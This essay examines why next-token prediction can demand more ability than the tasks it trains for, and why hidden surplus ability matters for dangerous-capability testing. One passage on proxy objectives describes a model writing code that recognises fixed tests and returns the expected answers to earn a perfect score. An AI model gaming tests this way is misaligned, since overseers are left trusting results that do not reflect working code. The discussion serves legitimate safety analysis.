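# Training objectives that demand more competence than the task they serve

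## The claim that a training objective can be harder than the task it serves

Developers train a machine-learning model by adjusting its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, to improve its score on a measurable quantity called the training objective. The intended task is what the developers want the model to do after training. The two often differ because the intended task may be difficult to measure or have too few examples to learn from. An objective that stands in for the task for such reasons is called a proxy objective.

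Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are the best-known case. Their developers want them to answer questions, write programs or draft letters. But in the first and largest stage of training, the objective is next-token prediction, which means assigning a probability to each token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next, given the text so far. Nobody needs the next word of a document that already exists. The objective is attractive because any page of text supplies its own answers, so nobody has to label anything by hand.

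*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2023) argues that predicting what a person wrote can take more ability than writing it, so a model trained on human writing could acquire abilities that human writers lack. This matters for AI safety because anyone who tests a model for dangerous abilities needs some idea of what it could have learned. If Yudkowsky is right, neither the intended task nor the competence of the people who wrote the training text sets an upper limit on those abilities.

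### How a prediction is scored

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates the arithmetic with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If each word is one token, the model reads "I" and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Only the probability it gave to "really", the actual next token, counts. The model then reads "I really" and the procedure repeats.

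Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, gives the usual formula for the penalty at each step, which is called surprisal: minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the true token. A probability of one half costs one bit, a quarter costs two bits, an eighth costs three. With some invented probabilities, the sentence comes out like this:

| Text so far | True next token | Probability the model gave it | Surprisal |
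|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 1/64 | 6 bits |
| I really | like | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| I really like | chocolate | 1/128 | 7 bits |

The loss, the penalty that training reduces, is the average number of bits per token, here 15 bits over three tokens, or 5. It is also called cross-entropy. (Raschka uses natural logarithms, which would change the 5 to roughly 3.5 and nothing else.) Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here 2 to the power 5, or 32, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 32 tokens. Lower is better for both. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats them as equivalent because each can be calculated from the other.

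Now suppose the writer has spent the previous three paragraphs comparing brands of cocoa. A model that uses those paragraphs might give "chocolate" a probability of 1/8, which lowers the word's surprisal from 7 bits to 3. The loss falls to about 3.7 bits and the perplexity to about 13. The whole gain comes from an inference about the writer's tastes, which the writer did not have to make.

In *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine a medical report on a patient who has become confused and developed tremors. The report continues, "Serum ammonia levels were found to be". The model must predict the result, which the doctor who wrote the report only had to copy down. The model gives a 70 percent probability to "elevated" and 20 percent to "normal", and the actual word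 is "normal", so the penalty is about 2.3 bits. The training procedure then moves every parameter a tiny distance in the direction that would have made "normal" more probable. Over many such corrections, whatever inside the model helps to predict laboratory results grows stronger.

A model that has gone through only this stage is called a base model. Post-training, often by reinforcement learning (which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward), then turns it into an assistant or an agent. In Raschka's account, the model gains knowledge in the prediction stage, and post-training lets it access that knowledge. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, goes further and describes the other techniques as mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. On either account, an assistant's abilities depend heavily on what the base model learned from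 prediction, even though users never ask the assistant to guess the next word.

### Two ways for a proxy to differ from the task

Most discussion of proxy objectives concerns proxies that reward the wrong thing. For instance, developers who want working programs may reward programs that pass a fixed set of tests. A model can then get a perfect score with code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers, even though the code doesn't do the task.

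A proxy can also require more ability than the intended task. To draft text that reads like a medical report, a model needs the vocabulary, the format and a sense of which findings usually go together, but predicting the exact words of particular reports requires something closer to diagnosis. A model could therefore do the intended task well while its loss was still far above its minimum, and further training on the same objective could keep building abilities the task doesn't require.

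Surplus ability is harder to notice than a proxy that rewards the wrong thing. Such a proxy tends to produce bad work, which somebody may eventually complain about. Surplus ability does not spoil the work, so developers can watch the model do its job for months without any sign that it could do more.

A training objective can both teach the wrong behavior and demand more competence than the task it serves. Next-token prediction rewards a model for giving high probability to a false statement wherever the author of the text was about to make one, even though an assistant ought to be accurate. Predicting which false statement a particular author would make at that point may also require more competence than knowing the truth.

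### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, posted his argument on 8 April 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. He asks the reader to imagine being in a box and having to predict each next word in all the text on the internet. He then asks whether the intelligence of the smartest person who wrote any of that text limits how difficult the job can be.

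He answers that there is no law that "a predictor only needs to be as intelligent as the generator", meaning whoever or whatever produced the text. The loss depends on the probability given to the word that was actually written, so the predictor gets no credit for favoring a plausible substitute. People also write many things they did not have to predict. They copy down the result of an experiment, report yesterday's news, or multiply two large primes and list the factors beside the product. A predictor that sees only the preceding text has to infer what the author looked up, observed or decided. The objective can therefore demand more than human ability, even though humans wrote the data.

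The example most relevant to testing is human error. People make mistakes when they talk, and a model trained on their words lowers its loss by predicting those mistakes, including which ones a given speaker will make. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows a man well enough to predict his slips. If she predicts them correctly, her performance of him will include every one, but that does not mean she is as error-prone as he is. Similarly, a much more capable process could have produced text at an ordinary human standard, mistakes included. So could a process that simply makes the same mistakes, and an observer may not be able to tell from the text alone which one did.

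Yudkowsky claims more in his summary than his examples support. He calls it a "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being an actual human. Several readers objected that the comparison has no clear meaning, since being a human has no fixed pass mark and people too could always do better at whatever they are doing. In the later discussion under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky accepted a more modest reading, that the prediction task is harder than performing as well as a human does. On that reading, the same is true of nearly any task, including chess and calculating the digits of pi, but many people get it wrong about language models. This is the defensible version of the claim, and it means that a model with human ability could still lower its loss by becoming more able.

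Some direct evidence supports the modest version. *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* reports an experiment in which people did consistently worse, in both first-guess accuracy and perplexity, than a small model of roughly the size and quality of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. Human performance is clearly not the ceiling. But a model can be superhuman at the objective and still have limited abilities, since a model of that quality could not sustain a coherent argument over a page. Most tokens in ordinary text depend on grammar, phrasing and common associations, and a model can get much better at predicting these without coming near the kinds of inference in Yudkowsky's examples.

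Predicting what people say can require predicting what happened. When a doctor truthfully records an ammonia level, nobody can reliably predict the record without predicting the level. The opposite view still has prominent defenders, including Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that mimicking what people say is not building a model of the world, and that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. This distinction is wrong as a description of the training objective. Sutton may still be right that models trained this way fail to learn much about the world, but that is a claim about the models, and the wording of the objective cannot settle it.

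### Three meanings of "demands"

Much of the disagreement arises because people use "demands" or "requires" for three different claims about an objective and an ability. Another thought experiment from Yudkowsky and Soares, in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, helps distinguish these claims. Tycho Brahe spent the late 1500s recording the positions of the planets but never found the laws that govern them. Johannes Kepler later worked out from Brahe's data that the orbits are ellipses. In the thought experiment, a model trained only on texts from before 1602 has to predict each position of Mars in Brahe's journal.

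An objective can "demand" an ability in the sense that the best possible score requires it. No model could predict the journal as closely as the records allow, including the nights when Mars seems to move backwards, without something equivalent to a correct account of how planets move. This kind of claim rests on an argument about the data, and it would hold even if nobody had ever built a language model. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, an earlier statement of the same thesis, uses chess as an example. If the internet contains many games played by Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human player, then the lowest loss on internet text requires chess at Stockfish's level, regardless of who typed the games in. The post explicitly makes no claim that a model would actually learn to play that well.

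"Demands" can also mean that training rewards the ability, so that a model with slightly more of it would score better by enough for training to act on. Showing this requires estimating how many tokens depend on the ability, how many bits it would save on each, and whether a partial grasp earns partial credit. In the Mars example, a partial grasp does earn credit, since a slightly better theory gives slightly better positions, but astronomical journals make up a very small share of all text. The researchers Paul Christiano and Jan Kulveit, replying to Yudkowsky in 2023, agreed that the objective isn't capped at human ability but disputed how much this reveals about models well short of perfect prediction.

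The strongest version of the claim is that training actually produces the ability. Only experiments on trained models can establish this, because the architecture may be unable to express the solution, the data or computing power may run out, or the model may find another way to score well. Babylonian astronomers forecast Mars by looking up what it had done 79 years before, with no theory of orbits, and a model might learn a similar shortcut. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves treat the sufficiency of present architectures, data and training methods as a separate question, and they mention studies in which language models trained on orbital trajectories failed to apply Newtonian mechanics.

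The name of the objective also doesn't reveal what training has built. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander compares next-token prediction with evolution, which selected humans for survival and reproduction but produced brains that can do arithmetic without thinking about either. He is arguing against dismissing a model as "just a next-token predictor", but the comparison is equally a reason not to assume a model has great ability merely because its objective would reward it. It also weakens Yudkowsky's closing inference that a system trained on such a different task would be unlikely to think as humans do. Yudkowsky may be right, but finding out would require looking inside the model.

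A model that has an ability may not show it when asked, and whether it does is a fourth question with its own evidence. Suppose the Mars predictor has learned that orbits are elliptical, and a user asks it to continue a scholarly essay from 1601 on why Mars appears to reverse direction. The most probable continuation is the explanation a scholar of 1601 would have given, which uses epicycles. A reader would see no sign of the ellipse, and would need a different prompt or further training to discover that the model had learned it.

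## Why predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Arguments that the lowest next-token loss requires great ability start from the advantages writers have over anyone trying to predict their text. Writers can work things out in one order and present them in another, know things they never write down, and spend an hour on a sentence. Computer scientists and physicists have studied simplified versions of these advantages, in which they can prove how large the gap between writing and predicting is. The gap is enormous in some cases, and in others it is infinite in theory but makes almost no practical difference.

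### When the answer comes before the working

Suppose a writer picks two different two-digit primes, multiplies them, and prints the product first and then the primes in ascending order: 8633, 89, 97. The writer only has to multiply, but a predictor working from left to right must factor 8633 to predict the primes that follow.

There are 21 two-digit primes and therefore 210 possible pairs. A predictor that cannot factor, and so treats the pairs as equally likely, gives the right one a probability of 1/210, which costs about 7.7 bits. A predictor that can factor gives it a probability of 1 and pays nothing. If the writer prints the primes first, no predictor can avoid paying 7.7 bits for them, but the product then takes only multiplication. Assuming that every predictor has at least learned which 210 products can occur, the costs are as follows:

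| Order on the page | Predictor | Cost of the product | Cost of the primes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product first | Can factor | 7.7 bits | 0 | 7.7 bits |
| Product first | Cannot factor | 7.7 bits | 7.7 bits | 15.4 bits |
| Primes first | Can multiply | 0 | 7.7 bits | 7.7 bits |

Under classical information theory, the lowest achievable total is the same in both orders. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as one of three apparent paradoxes, because order matters a great deal for any predictor with limited computing power. Language models learn English better from left to right than from right to left, and modern cryptography depends on functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

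With primes this small, prediction demands only modest skill. A predictor could memorize all 210 products, and even a partial grasp of arithmetic reduces its loss. For example, a product ending in 3 must come from primes ending in 1 and 3, or in 7 and 9, which leaves 55 pairs and a loss of about 5.8 bits. With primes of 300 digits each, memorizing is hopeless, the last digit still reduces the loss by only about two bits, and a predictor that cannot factor has a loss of nearly 2,000 bits on the pair. A computer can multiply two such primes in a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to factor the product.

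*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* gives the example of a list of hashes, each followed by its original text. A hash function turns any text into a short string of apparently random characters, and cryptographers design such functions so that nobody can feasibly recover the text from the string. The writer of the list only has to compute each hash from its text. A predictor sees the hash first, so it has to break the function or guess likely texts and hash each one until it finds a match. Tom Shlomi, replying to Yudkowsky, pointed out that ordinary texts also tend to describe an outcome before the events that produced it. For example, a news story may open with the verdict, and a scientific paper with its conclusion.

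Michael Kearns and colleagues formalized the general distinction in 1994. *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (2025) explains that they considered two ways to represent a probability distribution, such as a distribution over documents. A generator takes random bits and returns documents with the right frequencies. An evaluator takes a document and returns its probability. With unlimited computation, one can build either from the other. For example, to find a document's probability from a generator that uses 100 random bits, one can run the generator on all 2^100 settings of those bits and calculate the fraction that produce the document.

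Kearns and colleagues found a class of distributions that a learner can efficiently learn to generate samples from, but for which no efficient method can calculate the probability of a given sample. A method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. Their proof relies on a standard assumption of complexity theory, roughly that there is no general shortcut for counting the solutions of a logical formula. *Machine learning applications for noisy intermediate-scale quantum computers* (2022) draws a parallel with certain quantum circuits. A quantum computer can quickly produce a sample from such a circuit, but calculating that sample's probability is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

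Writing a text can also be harder than evaluating it. The cryptographer Moni Naor constructed distributions in which anyone can compute a document's probability from public information, but producing a new valid document requires a secret key. An accurate next-token predictor has to overcome the difficulties of both tasks, because multiplying its next-token probabilities gives the probability of a whole document, and drawing one token after another from them produces a new document.

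Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove this for documents that state a number and then its two prime factors, both long and random. A program can efficiently write such documents from scratch with exactly the right frequencies. But once the numbers are long enough, the statistical distance between the documents any efficient next-token predictor generates and the real ones is at least 0.99, where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means distributions with nothing in common. If a predictor could reliably continue such a document after the number, anyone could use it to factor numbers. Cao and Vempala assume that, for long enough primes, any efficient algorithm can factor at most 1 percent of products of two random primes. Nobody has proved this, but it is a common assumption in cryptography. A forum post, *theoretical limitations of autoregressive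 models*, makes the same argument without restricting it to transformers, the networks behind most current language models.

The gap between predicting and writing depends on the writer starting from a blank page. Someone continuing another person's document after "8633" must factor the number too. Christiano said in his reply to Yudkowsky that completing a given text so that it looks human is even harder than predicting it, because a predictor can spread its probability over several continuations and accept a moderate penalty, while someone completing the text has to commit to one. This matters when comparing the training objective with the intended task, since users give an assistant a prompt and ask for the rest. Correctly answering whatever a user asks may demand at least as much competence as prediction, even though composing a plausible document from scratch demands less.

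Factoring is one problem with a special structure. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, obtained a broader result with documents that consist of a logical formula followed by values of its variables that make it true. A writer can produce such documents cheaply by choosing the values first and then adding only conditions that they satisfy. Checking a finished document is also quick. But predicting the first value after the formula can require knowing whether the formula has a solution at all, which is the best-known NP-complete problem. (NP-complete problems have solutions that are easy to check, and nobody knows an efficient general method for finding them.)

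The proof turns any formula into a slightly larger one that always has a solution, but whose first variable can be true only if the original formula also has a solution. If the predictor gives "true" a nonzero probability in that position, the original formula is solvable. An exact next-token predictor would therefore solve every problem of this type.

Lin and colleagues let the model use any amount of data and computation in training, as long as the number of parameters grows no faster than a fixed power of the text's length. They assume that NP is not contained in P/poly, which means in effect that no precomputed advice of that size makes NP-complete problems easy to solve. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, but computer scientists widely believe it. Under the same assumption, the model cannot even approximate the right probabilities to within a constant factor.

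However, this theorem concerns the worst case. Every efficient predictor must fail on some formulas, but those could be so rare that they hardly affect the average loss. Lin and colleagues note that most questions about the average difficulty of NP-complete problems remain open. Cao and Vempala's assumption concerns typical products of primes, so failure does raise the loss in their example.

Some generators do make predictions easy to compute. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) describes a sampler that turns random numbers into texts in alphabetical order, so a larger number never gives an earlier text. All the texts that begin with the same words come from one unbroken range of numbers. Two binary searches find the ends of the range, and its length is the probability of those opening words. The probability of the next token is the length of the range for the opening words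 plus that token, divided by the length for the opening words alone. If an efficient sampler of this kind existed for texts that print a long product before its factors, it could therefore be used to factor the product.

The most extreme gaps are also the least useful to learn from. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a secret seed into a much longer sequence of bits. If secure generators exist, as cryptographers conjecture, no efficient predictor can guess the next bit noticeably better than chance, as Finzi and colleagues explain. If the seed is 128 bits and the output is a million bits, a predictor with unlimited time could try every seed and soon predict the rest perfectly, for a total loss of about 128 bits. An efficient predictor would have a loss close to a million bits, and making it slightly cleverer would not noticeably reduce that loss.

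Christiano illustrates the problem with a version of rock paper scissors in which each player sees an encrypted copy of the opponent's move in advance. Playing this game perfectly is harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem, yet a player who chooses at random wins a third of the time. The difficulty of perfect play therefore doesn't show how skilled that player is. Training a model to invert a process could plausibly make it more able only in milder cases, where understanding half of the process improves its predictions somewhat.

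### When the writer knows something the text leaves out

A writer usually knows what a document is about before writing the first word. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2026) builds this into a formal model of text. Each document has a hidden context, such as friends meeting in a bar, which makes some words (beer, wine) more likely and others less. The predictor isn't given the context and has to estimate it from the words so far. The doctor who copied down an ammonia level likewise had information that a predictor lacks.

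Even a very small amount of hidden information can make exact prediction surprisingly complicated. Consider a machine with two internal states, A and B, that prints one symbol at each step:

- From A it prints 1, and then stays in A or moves to B with equal chance.
- From B it either prints 1 and stays in B, or prints 0 and moves to A, again with equal chance.

An observer who sees only the symbols knows the state exactly after a 0, because the machine always moves to A when it prints a 0. After a 1, the state is uncertain. Suppose there have been n 1s since the last 0. The machine may have stayed in A for all n steps, or it may have moved to B at any one of the n steps and stayed there. Each of these n + 1 histories consists of n choices between two equally likely options, so each has probability (1/2)^n. The histories are equally likely and n of them end in B, so the probability that the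 machine is now in B is n/(n+1). It can print a 0 only from B, and does so half the time, so the next symbol is 0 with probability n/(2(n+1)).

| Ones since the last 0 | Probability that the machine is in B | Chance that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 3/8 |
| 10 | 10/11 | 5/11 |
| 100 | 100/101 | 50/101 |

The predictor's belief state is the set of probabilities it assigns to the hidden states, A and B, that may have produced what it has seen. Every value of n gives a different forecast, so an exact predictor has to tell infinitely many situations apart, even though the machine it predicts has only two hidden states. Researchers have since found belief states inside trained networks.

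The example comes from computational mechanics. *Informational and Causal Architecture of Discrete-Time Renewal Processes* (Marzen and Crutchfield, 2014) analyzes the same machine with 0 and 1 exchanged. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow. An exact predictor must keep track of at least the causal states, and here each count of ones is a separate causal state. Generating the sequence takes only two states, and one would not be enough because a one-state machine is just a biased coin.

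When the machine prints a 1 from state A, an observer cannot tell which state comes next, and this complicates prediction. If the current state and the printed symbol always determined the next state, an observer who once knew the state could follow the machine from then on, using no more states than the machine has. When they do not, a predictor usually needs infinitely many states, according to *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020). One of its examples is a three-state machine whose exact predictor needs uncountably many states, more than an infinite list could hold.

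For some sources, the smallest generator is more complicated than the predictor. *Prediction and generation of binary Markov processes* (Ruebeck et al., 2018) shows this for sources with two symbols in which the next symbol depends only on the last one. An exact predictor has to remember only that last symbol, while the smallest generator has three different designs for different ranges of the probabilities.

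Needing infinitely many states is also less demanding than it sounds, because predicting the two-state machine exactly only requires counting ones and putting the count into a short formula. An inexact count works almost as well, since the first few distinctions provide almost all the benefit. A predictor that ignores the past and always gives 0 its long-run frequency of 1/4 has a loss of 0.811 bits per symbol. If it remembers only whether the last symbol was a 0, its loss falls to 0.689. If it counts to three and treats all longer runs alike, its loss is 0.6784, about 0.0005 bits above the exact predictor's 0.6779. Marzen and Crutchfield likewise note that a model with a limited memory approximates this process well.

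No predictor can remove the remaining 0.678 bits, because nothing in the past determines what the machine will do next. To reach the lowest loss, a predictor therefore needs the right odds on the hidden state, but it doesn't need to know the state itself. In his reply to Yudkowsky, Kulveit similarly distinguished between systematic and random human errors. A predictor can learn systematic errors, often most simply by emulating the process that causes them, while predicting someone's random errors would be more like predicting lottery numbers.

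Real authors have far more hidden state than this machine, including their profession, their intentions and whatever they have just looked up. Some of it leaves clues that a capable predictor can use to reduce its loss by many bits, and some leaves no trace before the relevant word appears. The theory doesn't estimate the proportions, but it does show that the number of states needed for perfect prediction is a poor guide to how much ability good prediction takes.

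### When the writer takes longer than the predictor

Yudkowsky's original argument also compares the time available. People may spend hours or days writing a text, while a model has to predict it word by word "on the fly". The comparison depends on the fact that a transformer uses the same fixed stack of layers to compute the probabilities for each next token, however difficult that token is to predict.

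The number of layers limits consecutive steps more than total computation. Every token gets its own pass through the layers, and later tokens can use results computed at earlier ones, so total computation grows with the length of the text. But information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so a calculation in which each step needs the previous result has to fit within the number of layers.

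Suppose a text describes five numbered cups on a table, lists a thousand swaps between pairs of them, and then states the final order. The writer could watch the cups and update the order after each swap, which takes very little memory and no skill. A transformer that must give the final order immediately after the last swap has to combine all thousand swaps within its fixed number of layers. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that constant-depth circuits, built from gates that compare a weighted sum of their inputs with a threshold, can imitate any transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision. Complexity theorists believe, but have not proved, that reasonably sized circuits of this kind cannot track five objects through arbitrarily long sequences of swaps. If they are right, a transformer with any fixed number of layers will fail on some sufficiently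 long sequences, whatever its training data.

An author may discard many drafts, but the reader sees only the final one. A poet, for example, may choose the last word of a verse first and then look for an opening that leads to it. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) studies a formal version in which an efficient language model produces drafts and an efficient check rejects those that fail, though finding one that passes may take a great many attempts. Predicting the first word of the accepted draft requires knowing how likely a draft with that opening is to pass a check on its ending. Assuming that P is not equal to NP, for some combinations of model and check, no efficient next-token predictor can produce exactly the right set of possible texts, even if it doesn't have to match their probabilities. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) makes the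 related point that conditioning on a property of the whole text can be hard even when next-token probabilities are easy to compute.

The limit on consecutive steps applies to a single prediction. When a model writes, each token it produces becomes input that the next pass can build on. If the model lists the order of the cups after every swap, each line takes only one easy step. More generally, *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) states that a language model that can keep writing and reading its own output can carry out any computation.

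In ordinary next-token training the model has no such freedom. It reads a finished document and must give probabilities for the author's next token straight away, helped only by whatever working the author left on the page. A worked solution spreads the difficulty over many tokens, each fairly easy given the ones before. A polished paragraph conceals the hours of revision behind it, so the whole difficulty may fall on a few words. (How much models can in fact work out without written steps is something researchers can measure.)

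A model could write hidden notes before each prediction. Lin and colleagues show that their theorem does not apply to such models, but only if the notes come before the text they are supposed to help with. However, the notes make the loss hard to compute. The probability of the author's next token becomes a sum over every set of notes the model might have written, and computing that sum can take an impractical amount of time. Plain next-token prediction avoids this problem because a single pass gives the probability directly.

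If the usual assumptions of complexity theory hold, then, the models that developers train cannot do some of what the lowest loss requires. They can still write convincingly. Cao and Vempala's main theorem concerns recurrent neural networks, which process one token at a time and carry a working memory forward. They prove that minimizing next-token loss, with a suitable choice of network size, yields a model whose next k tokens no checker of limited size can reliably distinguish from real text. If a checker could, its verdicts could be used to build a slightly larger network with a lower loss. So once a slightly larger network no longer lowers the loss by enough, no such checker exists. The network's size grows only moderately with k, but its running time may grow exponentially, so the theorem is compatible with factoring being hard.

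A predictor that has too few steps to repeat the generator's work can even need concepts that the generator never used. Finzi and colleagues give the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbors. A predictor with unlimited computation can apply the rule as many times as necessary, but one with less computation does better by learning which shapes emerge, such as the gliders that travel across the grid, and how they behave when they meet. The generator doesn't need these concepts because it only applies the rule.

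Computational limits can also lead a predictor to give up on predicting part of the text. Kulveit points out that people and language models both have to decide where to use limited computation. If a document introduces a string as a list of random numbers, and working out how somebody produced them would take a great deal of computation, a sensible predictor spreads its probability evenly over the possible numbers and focuses on the rest of the page.

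## How strongly training rewards a rare ability

An ability can be necessary for the lowest possible loss and still have almost no influence on training. Training lowers the average loss over all tokens, and an ability affects that average only through the tokens it helps to predict:

*gain in average loss = share of tokens the ability helps × bits it saves on each*

If one token in a million is the answer to a factoring problem like 8633, and being able to factor saves a predictor 7.7 bits on that token, then learning to factor lowers its average loss by 0.0000077 bits per token. Saving a hundredth of a bit on one token in ten, perhaps by getting slightly better at predicting commas, would lower the average loss by 0.001 bits per token, about 130 times as much.

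People weigh tokens differently than the training loss does. Ward A, commenting under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, gives the example of a sentence that begins "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". A bit saved on "Kenya" counts for no more than a bit saved on "rainy", though a reader sees the country as the part that tests knowledge.

Still, an ability that brings only a tiny average gain can have many training examples. If it helps with one token in a million, a training set of ten trillion tokens contains ten million examples. Whether the model learns from them depends on whether training rewards small improvements, and on what else the model could do with the same parameters.

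### Whether small improvements pay

In Christiano's version of rock paper scissors, each player sees the opponent's move in encrypted form. A player who cannot break the encryption has a loss of 1.58 bits per move (the base-2 logarithm of 3), while a player who can has a loss of zero. Since the ability would help on every move, the formula gives it the largest gain the game allows. Yet training would not push a policy towards it, because a policy that is slightly better at codebreaking still wins a third of the time, so no small change to its parameters improves its score.

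Christiano similarly distinguished between perfect and actual performance for language models. He thought that reaching GPT-4's actual loss was probably much easier than matching human performance at the human task, even though reaching a perfect loss would be far harder.

Two-digit primes are a milder case, because even a partial grasp of arithmetic helps. With 300-digit primes, a model could save nearly 2,000 bits on each pair, so one pair in every 250 million tokens would in theory save the same 0.0000077 bits per token. But nobody knows what a useful next step would be after predicting the last digit.

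Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, combine rarity and difficulty in one formula. Gradient descent, the procedure that makes many tiny corrections to a model's parameters, follows the average over all examples. If a share p of the examples require an ability, the push towards it is therefore proportional to p, and the time needed to learn it is roughly

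*time ∝ κ / p*

Here κ is the ability's conditional complexity, the distance the parameters have to move divided by the progress each relevant example produces in that direction. κ depends on what the model has already learned. For example, computing the eighth power of a number may be very hard to learn directly, but a network that can already square a number only has to square three times in a row. In the encrypted game, the relevant examples produce no progress, so κ is effectively infinite.

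The 1/p in this formula is an approximation. *Physics of Skill Learning* notes that learning time is inversely proportional to frequency only under plain stochastic gradient descent, the simplest version of the procedure. Developers of language models mostly use variants such as AdamW, which rescale the correction to each parameter, so rarity may slow learning less in practice.

Later training can also strengthen an ability that next-token prediction rewarded only weakly, so the finished assistant may still have it. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues analyze texts that give the parity of a string of bits, meaning whether it contains an odd or even number of ones. A few of the texts are long because they show the working, and the rest are short. They show how reinforcement learning can improve on next-token prediction when the long texts are rare.

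### What else the model could learn

Even an ability that a model could learn step by step has to compete for the model's parameters. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu et al., 2025) tested this by training models on ordinary web text mixed with biographies of 320,000 invented people, each with five facts such as a birth date and an employer. The trained models then had to complete sentences about these people.

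Models with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up a quarter or less of the training text. Recall began to climb above about 30 percent. Below that threshold, more training barely helped. With a 20 percent share, accuracy was still near zero after the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times. The researchers found the same pattern when they varied the share of text that taught a simple skill, calculating the slope of a line between two points.

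Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by comparing training to packing a knapsack. A model of limited size does best by using each unit of capacity where it lowers the average loss most. For a fact, the reduction per unit of capacity is the fact's frequency times the bits it saves, divided by the capacity it takes up. If patterns in web text lower the loss more per unit, the model does best by using all its capacity to learn those patterns and ignoring the biographies.

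A larger model has already learned the most valuable web patterns, so it gains less by using more capacity on web text. Above some size, a model gains more by using that capacity on the biographies, and models go from recalling almost none of them to recalling most. A small model's failure to learn material is therefore weak evidence about whether a larger one will learn it. The explanation also led the researchers to a counterintuitive remedy, which was to remove a random part of the biographies while keeping their overall share of the training data the same. Models then memorized more people in total because each remaining fact appeared more often.

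Kulveit had made the general argument in his reply to Yudkowsky, under the name "cognitive economy". Because computation is limited, he wrote, we can infer very little about what a system will do from what its loss function would reward in principle. Human brains, among other things, predict sensory input. With unlimited resources, that task too would require understanding everything knowable about the observable universe. A friend of Kulveit's helped analyze the collisions that revealed the Higgs boson, which also involves predicting observations. But nobody would conclude from the brain's objective that people in general understand particle physics.

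This is a strong objection to inferring a particular ability from the objective alone. It is a weaker objection to expecting models to keep acquiring abilities of some kind, since the abilities that training rewards depend on what the model has already learned and how large it is.

### The argument from the last bits

The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that training rewards reasoning more as the loss falls. A model first learns which letters and words are common, then spelling and grammar, then which words belong to which topics. Once it has learned these, further gains must come from correcting errors such as losing track of an argument or having a character who died in chapter two speak in chapter nine. Correcting them lowers the average loss by only a fraction of a bit, but Gwern held that this last reduction requires the most of what people would call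 intelligence.

Gwern's argument is compatible with the formula for average gains. The 0.0000077 bits from factoring should be compared with the gains still available, not with the total loss of several bits, because the large, common gains run out. His argument also assumes that reasoning can reduce a good part of the remaining loss, and that the model can learn the reasoning rather than stalling or memorizing more facts.

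In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured the loss of Pythia models, a family of open language models, on each of about ten million tokens. Losses near zero were by far the most common, but they contributed little to the average. Most of the average came from tokens with losses between 5 and 10 bits. This fits the claim that models have little left to gain on easy tokens. However, a token may have a high loss because the model failed to make an inference, or because it is a surname that nothing in the text gives away, and the average loss does not distinguish between these cases.

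Michaud and colleagues also proposed a theory of the order in which models learn. They treat knowledge and skills as separate units, called quanta, which a model either has or lacks. Each unit lowers the loss by the same number of bits when it is needed, and the k-th most common unit is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+α), for some positive number α. If the model learns the most common units first, then after it has learned n of them, the loss it could still remove is proportional to 1/n^α.

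For the Pythia models, α was about 0.083. Halving the removable loss would then take roughly 4,000 times as many units, because 2^(1/0.083) is about 4,200. On this theory, rare abilities together account for much of the remaining possible reduction in loss, even though any one of them would reduce it very little. Gwern's claim about the whole is therefore compatible with Kulveit's doubt about a particular ability.

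One test of the theory used 500 small tasks. Each input contained a task label and a string of 100 bits, and the right answer was the parity of three bits whose positions depended on the task. The hundredth most common task appeared about 630 times less often than the first. Networks learned the tasks roughly in order of frequency. They learned each one quite suddenly, while the average loss fell smoothly.

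Evidence that language models learn this way is much weaker. Michaud and colleagues grouped tokens that seemed to draw on the same skill in a small Pythia model. The group sizes fell at about the predicted rate, but the margin of error was wide. On most tokens, loss improved at several model sizes instead of dropping at one. They think their riskiest assumption is that everything a model learns comes in discrete units.

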